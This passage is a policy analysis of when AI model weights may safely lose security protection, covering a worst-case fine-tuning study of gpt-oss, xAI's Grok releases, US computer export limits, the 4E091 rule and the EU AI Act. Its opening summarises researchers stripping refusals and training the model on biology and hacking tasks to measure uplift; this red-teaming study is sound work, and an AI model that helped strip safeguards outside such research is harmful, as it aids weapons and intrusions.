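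Wallace and colleagues gave the model a web browser and trained it on biology questions, some about laboratory protocols in which another model had planted errors. They compared the trained model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical know-how and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with the researchers. The model scored about the same as o3 on those and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing. It also clearly beat the open-weight models on a new test made from protocols that experts had never put online, but it remained below human experts at debugging published protocols.

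The researchers trained the model in hacking on 264 challenges from security competitions. Its score on harder, professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless it received hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts on their own computer, but doing so against a live system would probably attract attention.

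OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how the company decided to publish the models. OpenAI first asked whether an attacker could raise the model to High capability in biology or hacking. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods hadn't done so. The company then asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level.

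The first question applies a fixed threshold, and the second compares the model with its rivals. OpenAI had reason to publish only because both answers were reassuring, and the first mattered more. If the model had reached High, the existence of a similar open-weight model would have been a much weaker reason to publish, since High means that the model could help novices make weapons. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on the comparison alone. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 84 on Heron's pathogen test, the danger begins at 100, and each developer publishes a model 3 points better than the last. Each release adds only 3 points, but the sixth scores 102, which is above the danger level.

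The study probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers didn't retrain the competing models. It may also understate how dangerous gpt-oss could become, because they used fairly little training data and a simple harness, didn't add back the biological texts that OpenAI had removed before training, and had only the techniques available in 2025. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio's tests give some outside support to the biology results.

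Halving some of a model's biology data may not be enough to dilute it as Russia diluted its weapons uranium. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets before training gpt-oss, but not before training o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. Once the researchers had removed the refusals from both, the two did about equally well on biology, so the cut had no clear effect. The experiment doesn't show what removing nearly all of the data would do.

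### How xAI published older Grok models

Elon Musk's company xAI has published weights for a different reason. When Musk launched Grok 3 in February 2025, he said that xAI's general approach was to publish the previous version once the next one was fully out. The company had already released Grok-1, a base model not tuned for conversation, in March 2024. In August 2025, the same month as gpt-oss, it released the weights of Grok 2.5. Musk called Grok 2.5 xAI's best model of 2024 and said that Grok 3's weights would follow in about six months.

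Under xAI's rule, a model's weights lose all protection once the company has a better model, so protection depends entirely on a comparison between models. The rule tracks the old model's strategic value to xAI but not its marginal uplift for a thief, because the old model can remain useful to others after xAI has improved on it.

xAI doesn't appear to have published a study like OpenAI's with either release. It did have a safety policy by the time of the second. METR counts the company among the nine with capability thresholds, but in the passage METR quotes, xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

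Releasing Grok 2.5's weights was still probably safe, because by August 2025 anyone could download DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss, which were stronger at most things than a leading model from 2024. Testing Grok 2.5 on pathogens or hacking might well have confirmed that it added nothing to what those models could do. But a model's age can't establish that for every dangerous task.

Under OpenAI's method, a High score would have stopped the release of the weights. Musk announced the release date for Grok 3's weights half a year in advance, when nobody could know which models would be free to download by then or how much more people would have learned to get out of Grok 3.

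## Supercomputer export limits that rose with the market, 1996 to 2006

xAI publishes an old Grok model once it has a better one. The United States used to treat fast computers in much the same way. Companies needed a government licence to export the fastest machines to certain countries, and as computers improved the government kept raising the speed at which that requirement began. A machine that needed a licence one year could leave without one a few years later, although it could still do everything it had done before.

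### Speed limits and country tiers

American officials feared that foreign militaries would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, break codes and develop better conventional weapons. They measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the limits repeatedly between 1998 and 2006. In *Export Controls* (1998), it cautioned that a computer with a higher MTOPS figure has greater raw speed but does not necessarily run a particular program better.

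In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers according to the risk it saw in selling to them. (These tiers sort buyers, unlike the security tiers that sort model weights.)

| Tier | Examples | Rule from January 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan | No licence |
| 2 | Much of Latin America, Africa and Asia | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Israel | Licence from 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for civilian ones |
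| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya | Exports essentially banned |

The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Most of the later argument concerned tier 3. The dates below come mainly from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study by two researchers who advised Congress.

| Date | Speed above which exports needed a licence (tier 3 from 1996) |
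|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, with 6,500 for military ones from early 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

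The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, fast enough that in 1996 an American company would have needed a licence to sell it to the Russian army. The old machines remained useful, though. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an anecdote that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a computer of 958 MTOPS.

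The 2006 measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, starts with a machine's peak speed, in trillions of additions and multiplications of long decimal numbers per second. It multiplies that speed by 0.9 for machines with vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for all others. A vector machine therefore reached the limit of 0.75 at about 0.83 trillion operations a second, and any other machine at 2.5 trillion. This let the government control specialised supercomputers more tightly than machines that anyone could assemble from common parts.

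### Why a limit needs two bounds

The 1996 limits drew on a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that controlling computer exports makes sense only if three conditions hold: a problem of great importance to national security requires a fast computer, a country of concern has the scientists and the military means to work on that problem, and the computers have features that make them possible to control.

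The researchers turned these premises into two numbers. The lower bound is the speed below which the government can no longer keep computers away from the countries it worries about, so a limit set any lower would burden American companies without stopping those countries. To estimate this bound, the researchers considered a machine's speed and size, the number sold and the sales channels, the price of the cheapest version, and how easily an owner could upgrade it. They also allowed up to two years after a product's launch for its market to mature.

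The upper bound is the speed needed by the least demanding important military application that still lies above the lower bound. If the limit were higher than that, a foreign military could buy a suitable machine without a licence. With *L* for the lower bound, *H* for the upper bound and *T* for the licensing limit, a useful limit has to satisfy:

$$L(t) \le T < H(t)$$

In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound for an enforceable limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found that a group of research and weapons-design applications started at about 7,000, and a group of military operations, such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000. So a limit of 6,000 would have been both enforceable and useful.

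They expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. The government could then no longer protect the 7,000 group, and the 10,000 group would set the upper bound. They expected the lower bound to pass 16,000 before 2000, after which a limit would be useful only if some important application needed more than that. They conjectured that most military applications already ran on machines nobody could control, or would before the end of the decade.

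If there was room between the bounds, Goodman and colleagues advised setting the limit near one or the other, depending on how cautious the government wanted to be. They wanted officials to recalculate both bounds at least once a year. They also wanted officials to keep a list of the applications that justified the controls, and to delete an application once somebody showed that it ran well enough on uncontrollable machines.

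The government followed this reasoning only in part. Its 1996 limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in tier 3 was at the top of the 1995 range. Its limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers was well below what the study considered enforceable, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it. Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer used the same three premises in their 1998 follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*.

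### Two meanings of "available"

Estimates of the lower bound depended on what counted as available. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, a product has "foreign availability" if controlled countries can get it without restriction from sources outside the United States, in enough quantity and of good enough quality to make the American control ineffective.

By this test, fast computers were mostly unavailable. In a second report from September 1998, also called *Export Controls* (1998), GAO found that subsidiaries of American companies, which had to obey American rules, dominated sales abroad. Japan and Germany had similar controls. One German company had sold a few machines above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries, and no American company reported losing a sale there to a foreign competitor. A Department of Energy official said Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS.

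The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was a "Cold War concept" and too narrow. It preferred to consider worldwide availability, including American machines already in use abroad and the resale market. This objection is reasonable, because a computer is just as useful to a weapons laboratory in China whether it came from the United States or Japan. But the broader test requires evidence of how many machines are in circulation and how much it would cost to track them. GAO asked Commerce for that evidence and didn't get it. Commerce had also said in its March 1998 annual report that limits should be set above the level of foreign availability.

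The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency added that the United States helped create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. Raising the limit put more machines abroad, and officials could then cite those machines as a reason to raise it again.

### What GAO found missing

GAO's first 1998 report examined the basis for the 1996 limits. The Stanford researchers had given only vague criteria for when a computer became uncontrollable. They suggested, for example, that machines could become hard to track at anywhere from 200 units to several thousand. The government had also asked them to assess how countries of concern could use fast computers for military purposes, but they covered only American uses. Goodman told GAO that the government didn't collect enough data for such an assessment.

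The Defense Department said it had "considered" the risks in 1995, but during the review its own officials had told GAO that nobody had assessed the threat. A former senior official explained that Defense had not assessed it because nobody had asked it to.

In a June 1998 study of nuclear uses, two and a half years after the limits went up, the Department of Energy found that fast computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially if a treaty banned test explosions. It also found that India and Pakistan could make better use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS because their nuclear tests in May 1998 had given them data for simulations. The same computers had become more useful to weapons designers while becoming more common on the market. An AI model's potential for misuse can also rise when people find better tools for it.

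Congress had already become impatient, and a law of November 1997 required the President to justify any new limit in a report. The report had to cover the availability of such computers from other countries, all their potential uses of military significance, and the effect of those uses on American security. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that President Clinton's report for the July 1999 rise left out the effect on security. His report instead discussed the importance of the computer industry and warned that outdated limits would harm the companies whose products the military relied on.

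The administration also conceded that computers of any speed could have important military uses. It raised the limits anyway because it considered machines within the new limits too common to control. The new limits of 6,500 and 12,300 MTOPS were close to the 6,250 and 12,251 that Intel expected from computers with four and eight Pentium processors by July 2000.

The next review, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), found that the limits no longer controlled much. By the time the limit for tier 3 rose to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, clusters of ordinary computers had already reached about 70,000. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". Experts at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, pointed out that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because its owners had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer's software did automatically.

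GAO wanted Commerce to convene a panel of experts on better ways to control computer exports, and Defense to work out what countermeasures the country needed. Both departments broadly accepted the findings but said they were already reviewing these matters with other agencies. They gave GAO no documents to support this. Commerce convened a panel in 2004, and the panel's work led to the new measure of 2006.

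Officials had usually studied availability more than any other part of the case for raising a limit, but in *Export Controls* (2002) GAO found that they had misjudged even that. They had raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS because they expected servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors to be widely available by early 2002. President Bush's report named ten companies that would make these servers, but when GAO contacted them, only Unisys was doing so. Several others planned to wait until 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make them.

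The computer industry had made the prediction, and an industry coalition's letter had prompted the review of the limit. Commerce officials told GAO that they hadn't formally studied foreign availability because the industry had made its case informally.

Commerce insisted that it had reviewed the matter thoroughly. The State Department admitted several shortcomings but argued that clusters made control impossible anyway. Defense had concluded in October 2001 that a cluster did not match a single fast machine, so the departments disagreed on the main argument for the change.

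In the fifth round, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) examined the change to 0.75 weighted teraflops. GAO couldn't tell from the agencies' documents why they had chosen that figure over the others they considered. Since 2002 Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export to tier 3 countries, with extensive conditions. Under the new limit, 28 of them could have been exported without a licence or conditions.

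Commerce replied that the agencies had spent two years on the review and had checked their information on foreign machines against Defense's tests. Defense said that military work ran on computers of every speed, from desktops up, so listing every use was impractical. It said export controls could only keep rivals from the most efficient and reliable machines. It added that computers lasted three to six years and that many of those exported since 2002 were already obsolete or becoming so.

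Defense's argument is the best reply the government gave to GAO, but it changes the purpose of the controls. In 1995 the government asked which weapons a foreign military could develop with a given machine, which concerns misuse potential. By 2006 it was trying to preserve the American lead, which concerns strategic value. GAO answered that a computer the United States had outgrown could still be militarily useful to others. It also noted that the agencies had never asked Congress to drop a requirement they considered impractical.

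The agencies had some reason to neglect military use. If nobody could stop China from getting a computer, knowing how China would use it wouldn't make an export limit effective. But its military uses still determine how much effort to spend on control and which defences to prepare once control fails. GAO later closed its 2002 recommendation as not implemented and concluded that the government had raised the limits several times without adequate justification.

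### The two bounds for one set of weights

The Stanford method also applies to Heron, the invented model. Here the lower bound is the score of the best model that anyone can download, and the upper bound is the score needed for the next harmful task that no downloadable model can do.

The hacking scores come from the earlier worked example, where Heron starts at 100 and the best open-weight model starts at 84 but improves faster. Suppose a model needs a score of 92 to break into a poorly defended company and 103 to break into a well-defended one.

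| Month | Lower bound | Upper bound | Heron | Break-ins that a stolen Heron makes newly possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 92 | 100 | Poorly defended companies |
| 4 | 92 | 103 | 102 | None |
| 6 | 96 | 103 | 103 | Well-defended companies |
| 10 | 104 | None | 105 | None |

At month 4 the developer could set the score above which models require SL3 anywhere between 92 and 103. If it chose 103, Heron would drop to SL2. A thief who copied it then could break into well-defended companies two months later, using tools that didn't exist at the time of the theft. If it chose 93, Heron would stay at SL3 and the developer would pay for at most six more months of protection. By month 10 the risk of hacking no longer justifies SL3, although Heron still scores one point higher than any open-weight model.

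The earlier formula would still give a marginal uplift of 1 point at month 10. The two bounds give a different answer because under them an advantage counts only if it makes another harmful task possible. The result therefore depends on a complete list of harmful tasks, and the American government never produced such a list for computers.

Pathogen coaching gives the opposite result. Open-weight models stay at 84, and the danger begins at 100, so Heron has to stay at SL3 whatever happens in hacking.

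### Where computers and weights differ

Computers spread gradually as companies sold them, so Goodman and colleagues could forecast the lower bound from product cycles. An open-weight model becomes available to everyone on whatever day its developer decides to publish it. However, anyone can confirm that a published model exists and test it, so a developer could prove availability much more easily than Commerce could.

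A computer's speed follows from its design and roughly indicates what work it can do, but AI models with the same general score may differ widely in how well they can coach someone through making a pathogen. The American rule on exporting model weights, issued in January 2025, nevertheless relied mainly on the computing power used in training.

To make use of a fast computer, a weapons designer also needed software and, for nuclear simulations, data from real test explosions. Few countries had such data, so an uncontrolled computer removed only one of several obstacles. A model's weights already contain much of the knowledge that a graduate like the one Heron coaches would lack, so getting the upper bound wrong could do more harm with weights than it did with computers.

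Governments could sometimes get a computer back. In 1997 a Chinese military research institute obtained a Sun Microsystems machine without a licence, and it was returned to the United States that November. IBM computers that reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory stayed in Russia, but after two years of negotiation Russia moved them to a commercial centre. A stolen model can't be recalled in this way and, unlike a computer, doesn't wear out after six years.

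Export limits cost companies sales, so the industry lobbied publicly to relax them. The government had to justify each change to Congress, and GAO could examine it. By contrast, a developer that lowers the security tier of an old model saves itself money and effort, and outsiders may never learn of the change.

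## Two laws that measure models against the frontier

American officials had stopped restricting exports of older computers largely because the machines were too common to control. In January 2025 they applied the same idea to model weights, in an export rule that would stop restricting a closed model's weights once someone published the weights of a better model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose models match the most advanced ones. Under both laws, a developer's duty to protect a model's weights depends on a legal status that the model can lose, though neither law sorts weights into tiers like RAND's.

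### What control number 4E091 covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) a week before President Biden left office. Most of the rule concerned AI chips, but it also created control number 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more.

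An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Developers had to count all the operations used in training, including later fine-tuning, but not those used to collect data. In the bureau's example of a simple network with *N* weights, each piece of training data takes 2*N* operations on the way forward through the network and 4*N* on the way back, so *D* pieces take 6*ND*. By that formula, training a model with a trillion weights (10¹²) on 20 trillion pieces of text (2 × 10¹³) takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the model falls under 4E091.

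The bureau anticipated that a developer might try to stay under the limit by training a small model on a large one's output. If more than 10 per cent of the operations used unpublished data that a single other model had generated, the developer had to add the operations spent generating the data and, if the other model was closed, the operations spent training it.

Exporting weights covered by 4E091 to any country required a licence. The bureau would normally refuse one if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 partner countries, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. But companies based in the partner countries could receive weights without a licence and store them anywhere except Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, if the storage met certain security conditions. The bureau put no new limits on using a model remotely.

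The Bureau of Industry and Security had two reasons for being this strict, both of which follow from the fact that a theft of weights can't be undone. A terrorist group that obtained the weights might keep the model's abilities permanently, and anyone who diverted one copy could spread it around the world.

The bureau started at 10²⁶ for a different reason. It conceded that smaller models "have shown concerning capabilities", but judged that controlling them would be ineffective because their weights were already in data centres around the world and foreign companies offered similar models. The Commerce Department had raised its computer limits for much the same reason.

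The bureau also treated training operations as a "reasonable proxy" for performance. It cited research showing that, for a fixed model design, more computation generally gives a better model. It promised to consider better measures as they appeared.

### Two ways out of 4E091

A model could leave 4E091 if its own developer published the weights. The bureau exempted published models because it thought that, "for now", their benefits outweighed their risks. It mentioned small research groups that study AI safety and small companies that build translation software. It also knew of no published model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the exemption had little effect at the time. Still, a company needed a licence to store its best model in an unapproved foreign data centre, but not to post the same file for everybody.

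A closed model could also leave because of somebody else's publication. Let *N* be the number of operations used to train it. Let *P* be the number needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, using the most efficient published methods and judging by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". The model stayed under 4E091 only if

$$N \ge \max(10^{26},\ P)$$

Suppose that Heron, the invented model, took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. At first, a developer could match the best published model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the limit stays at 10²⁶ and 4E091 covers Heron. Then somebody publishes a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match. The limit rises to 3 × 10²⁶ and 4E091 no longer covers Heron, so its developer no longer needs a 4E091 licence to export the weights and no longer has to ensure that a foreign data centre meets the storage conditions. A rival's closed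 model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations remains controlled.

The bureau argued that anybody with harmful plans could download the published model, and so "will have no incentive to divert the model weights of less powerful closed models". The argument would be right if the exemption covered only closed models that were worse than the published one at everything dangerous, but the exemption was wider in two ways.

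One problem is that the test counted operations rather than abilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security itself wrote that closed developers get more out of the same computation because they have secret techniques. Heron's developer might therefore have needed only 2 × 10²⁶ operations to build a better model than published methods produce with 3 × 10²⁶. Heron would then leave control despite being the stronger model. Conversely, a poorly trained model that used 4 × 10²⁶ operations would stay under control even if the published model were better.

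The other problem is that widely used benchmarks measure general ability. A published model that was better in general but useless for pathogen coaching could still end the controls on Heron. With open-weight models only about four months behind in general ability, a closed model near the limit might have stayed controlled for less than a year.

The bureau made the exit permanent by adding that the number of operations "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Suppose better training methods later halve the operations needed to match the published model, from 3 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁶. The provision keeps the limit at 3 × 10²⁶. Without it, the limit would fall to 1.5 × 10²⁶ and Heron, at 2 × 10²⁶, would come back under control. Exporters gained certainty, but the test did not allow for people learning to get more out of Heron after it left control.

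An exporter could decide for itself that its model was exempt, relying on guidance from the bureau or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. It could also ask the bureau to classify the model. An exporter that decided for itself didn't have to announce the decision.

### Further training of a published model

Companies often train open-weight models further for their own purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security didn't want this to subject the resulting models to export controls, so it exempted them if the extra training used no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of *P*, whichever was higher.

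When *P* is 10²⁶, the two limits are equal. In the example, *P* has risen to 3 × 10²⁶, so the limit is 7.5 × 10²⁵. A company could add 7 × 10²⁵ operations to the published model, keep the result secret and export it without a licence. If it added 8 × 10²⁵, the result would fall under 4E091. (The bureau's introduction to the rule gives the lower limit as 2 × 10²⁵, but the regulation itself has 2.5 × 10²⁵, and the way the two limits meet at 10²⁶ suggests that the higher figure was the intended one.)

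Further training can add dangerous abilities, as it did with GLM-5.3. So an exempt model could do things that no published model can, and a thief would have a good reason to steal it.

### Conditions for storing weights abroad

A foreign data centre that held 4E091 weights under the licence exception had to meet three sets of conditions.

| Area | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Buildings and basic security | The American government's strictest standard for commercial cloud services, with a yearly check by an accredited outside assessor; no windows in the main server areas; guards patrolling around the clock, or intrusion alarms with a response within 15 minutes |
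| Weights | Storage on devices that no other organisation uses; a review of every interface that gives access to the weights; a cap on how much data each interface can send out |
| Staff | Vetting of anybody with unescorted access; no former employees of the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an embargoed country; a programme against insider threats |

The cap was the most specific protection against theft. The data centre had to work out how much data each interface needed to send for its legitimate purpose, and prevent it from sending more. If the permitted rate would still let somebody extract the weights in six months or less, the data centre had to restrict that interface to a narrow set of functions, such as answering users' questions. For a two-terabyte model, this restriction applied to any interface allowed to send more than about 127 kilobytes a second, a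 rate slower than an ordinary home connection.

These measures resemble parts of RAND's SL3 and SL4, but the bureau didn't say which class of attacker they should stop. They also applied only abroad. A developer that kept its weights in the United States was not exporting them, so 4E091 did not require it to protect them.

The rule's chip controls were also tied to the frontier. Approved companies from countries outside the partner group could build computing clusters, but the permitted size lagged about 12 months behind what the bureau expected the most advanced models to need. The permitted size grew eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. The bureau expected this delay to give people time to understand each generation of models and develop protections before the largest clusters and most advanced weights spread. Toner's "adaptation buffer" is a similar idea.

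### The withdrawal, and a new federal review

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, and the conditions on storage were to follow in January 2026. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before either date. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement.

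No exporter ever had to comply with 4E091, so nobody knows whether its exemptions would have worked. The rule is still evidence of how American officials thought about ageing models. Any replacement that covers weights would have to settle again whether a published model can exempt a closed one from control.

In June 2026 President Trump took a different approach, ordering officials to design a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models before their release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the version that officials showed companies in August covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open-weight models, and its text rules out reading it as a restriction on open models after release.

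During the 30-day review before release, a company would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and keep detailed logs. Axios doesn't report any requirement for the model's weights after release, or any rule for what happens once the model is no longer state-of-the-art.

If an older model stops being covered, the public may never learn why, or even that it was covered. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration doesn't plan to publish the framework, and that the June order allows officials to classify the tests they use to decide which models it covers. The director of the National Security Agency, which does electronic spying and protects government systems, makes that decision.

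Open-weight models may not stay excluded. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told AI companies in August that they were considering adding such models. But a voluntary scheme would have little influence over the strongest of them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying that the scheme was never going to suit Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. American officials can still test a published model without its developer's help, as CAISI did with Kimi K3.

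Leaving out open-weight models makes sense if the aim is to prevent theft, since nobody needs to steal a public file. It makes less sense for a review meant to find dangers before release, because a published model can't be withdrawn if a danger turns up later.

### Systemic risk under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and places the heaviest duties on providers of those "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model gets this status if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

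High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Unlike RAND's definition of a frontier model, this definition doesn't fix the comparison at the time of development, so a model that met it two years ago may no longer do so.

The law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and it doesn't rise by itself as the frontier advances. Heron might no longer meet the definition of a model with systemic risk, since four rivals are stronger, but it still counts as one under the presumption because its training used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twenty times the threshold.

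Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* requires providers of models with this status to test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), an overview by the law firm Hogan Lovells, also lists an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". This is the duty most relevant to theft, but "adequate" is not tied to any class of attacker. A model that loses the status would also lose this legal protection.

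### How a model loses systemic-risk status

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the current text of the procedure. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the 10²⁵ figure, or of learning that it will. With that notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model keeps its systemic-risk status.

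This opportunity comes at the start of a model's life, sometimes before training has finished. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, explains that developers plan their computing in advance. An argument that a model has been surpassed would be no use that early, because the model is usually new.

Article 52 also gives some providers the right to ask for reassessment, but only for models that the Commission itself has designated. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, using criteria in an annex to the Act. According to a European Commission page of answers about AI agents, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Commission can therefore designate an unusually capable model even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

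Suppose the Commission designates such a model on 1 March 2027. From 1 September, the provider can ask for a reassessment, and must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must take the request into account but can decline to reassess. If it reassesses and confirms the designation on 1 December, the provider can ask again from 1 June 2028.

The release of much stronger models could count as a new reason, since the status is meant for models that match the most advanced. The publication of a model with the same abilities would be a better reason. The criteria also include how many businesses and people use a model. This could mislead the Commission about a retired model, because it has no users once its developer stops serving it, but its weights remain as useful to a thief as before.

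The provider of a model designated below 10²⁵ operations can ask every six months for the designation to be reassessed and lifted. Oddly, Article 52 gives no equivalent right to the provider of a model that has the status because it exceeds that figure. Unless the Commission accepted an argument against the status at the start, that provider has to wait for the Commission to act.

Article 51 lets the Commission amend the threshold to reflect the state of the art. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice have doubted that 10²⁵ will remain suitable. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they stress that the Act's definition depends on the most advanced models. They drafted the safety and security chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. The 10²⁵ threshold may have suited the handful of models that exceeded it when the Act passed,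 but many more companies now train at that scale.

If the Commission raised the figure to 10²⁶, every model between the two figures would lose the presumption on the same day, without anyone having tested them. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations could lose it even if it was unusually good at biology, though the Commission could then designate it individually. The United States raised its computer limits in the same wholesale way, but the EU procedure is more open because the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block the change.

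The Commission also has to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, so a model's removal should be visible. It is unclear whether any model has lost the status.

### Security in the Code of Practice

The Act does not define "adequate" cybersecurity, but companies can use the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they have achieved it. The Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security.

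Each company that signs the chapter has to set a security goal that names the attackers its protections should stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and any other attackers the company expects. In choosing them, the company considers what its models can do now and what it expects them to do. The Code doesn't prescribe one of RAND's levels, so two companies with similar models could set different goals.

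The Code requires signatories to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them, even if the model has been retired. Anthropic has promised to preserve released models, and because it signed the Code, in principle it has to protect their weights for as long as it keeps them. None of the companies' own policies is as clear on this point. The Code's measures include a register of everywhere the weights are stored, which would help a company keep track of old copies.

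Samwald and colleagues also wrote an exemption that frees signatories from applying the security commitment to any model less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption follows the same reasoning as 4E091, but it compares capabilities directly instead of counting operations. A secretly efficient model would therefore not be exempt just because its training took few operations.

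The Code doesn't define "inferior". Suppose an open-weight model beats Heron at mathematics, programming and hacking but is much worse at pathogen coaching. Heron is inferior overall, so its developer could claim the exemption and stop protecting the one ability a thief would still want. If the exemption requires a model to be inferior in every dangerous respect, Heron stays protected. The commitment is meant to keep the risks from theft acceptable, which favours the stricter reading, though a company looking to save money might prefer the looser one.

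### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Code also relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks the company has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. It must not raise materially new ways of causing harm, and the company must know of no other difference that would increase the risk. The company also needs detailed knowledge of the earlier model, so that model is usually one of the company's own.

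A company whose reference model scores 100 on the pathogen test could use this route for a smaller model that scores 97, but not for one that scores 104. The comparison is with a particular model that has passed an assessment, so the standard doesn't rise when a rival publishes a more dangerous model.

Models that qualify as similarly safe get less outside scrutiny. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories normally need independent evaluators unless their model is similarly safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that signatories don't have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and reports for similarly safe models. METR's (2025) template for these frameworks has a section on the "similarly safe" test, followed by one on estimating when a company's models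 will reach higher tiers.

The test does not lower the protection of a model's weights, but it could affect a later decision to do so. There would be less evidence about a model released without outside evaluation. If its reference model turned out to be more dangerous than the company thought, the mistake would carry over to every model judged by comparison with that reference model.

### The exits compared

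| | 4E091, never enforced | Systemic-risk status in the AI Act | Security commitment in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model is compared with | The best published model, by training operations | The most advanced models, with a presumption above 10²⁵ operations | Any published model, by capability |
| What ends the duty | The developer publishes the weights, or somebody publishes a model that takes more operations to match | The Commission accepts an argument at notification, reassesses a model it designated, or raises the figure | The company publishes or deletes the weights, or somebody publishes a more capable model |
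| Who decides | The exporter, or the bureau if asked | The Commission | The company |

Heron stays covered in all three columns as long as its four stronger rivals stay closed and no published model beats it. In theory, it could fall outside the AI Act's relative definition, but the presumption keeps it covered. So neither the American rule nor the Code would have lowered protection merely because another company had built a better model and kept it closed.

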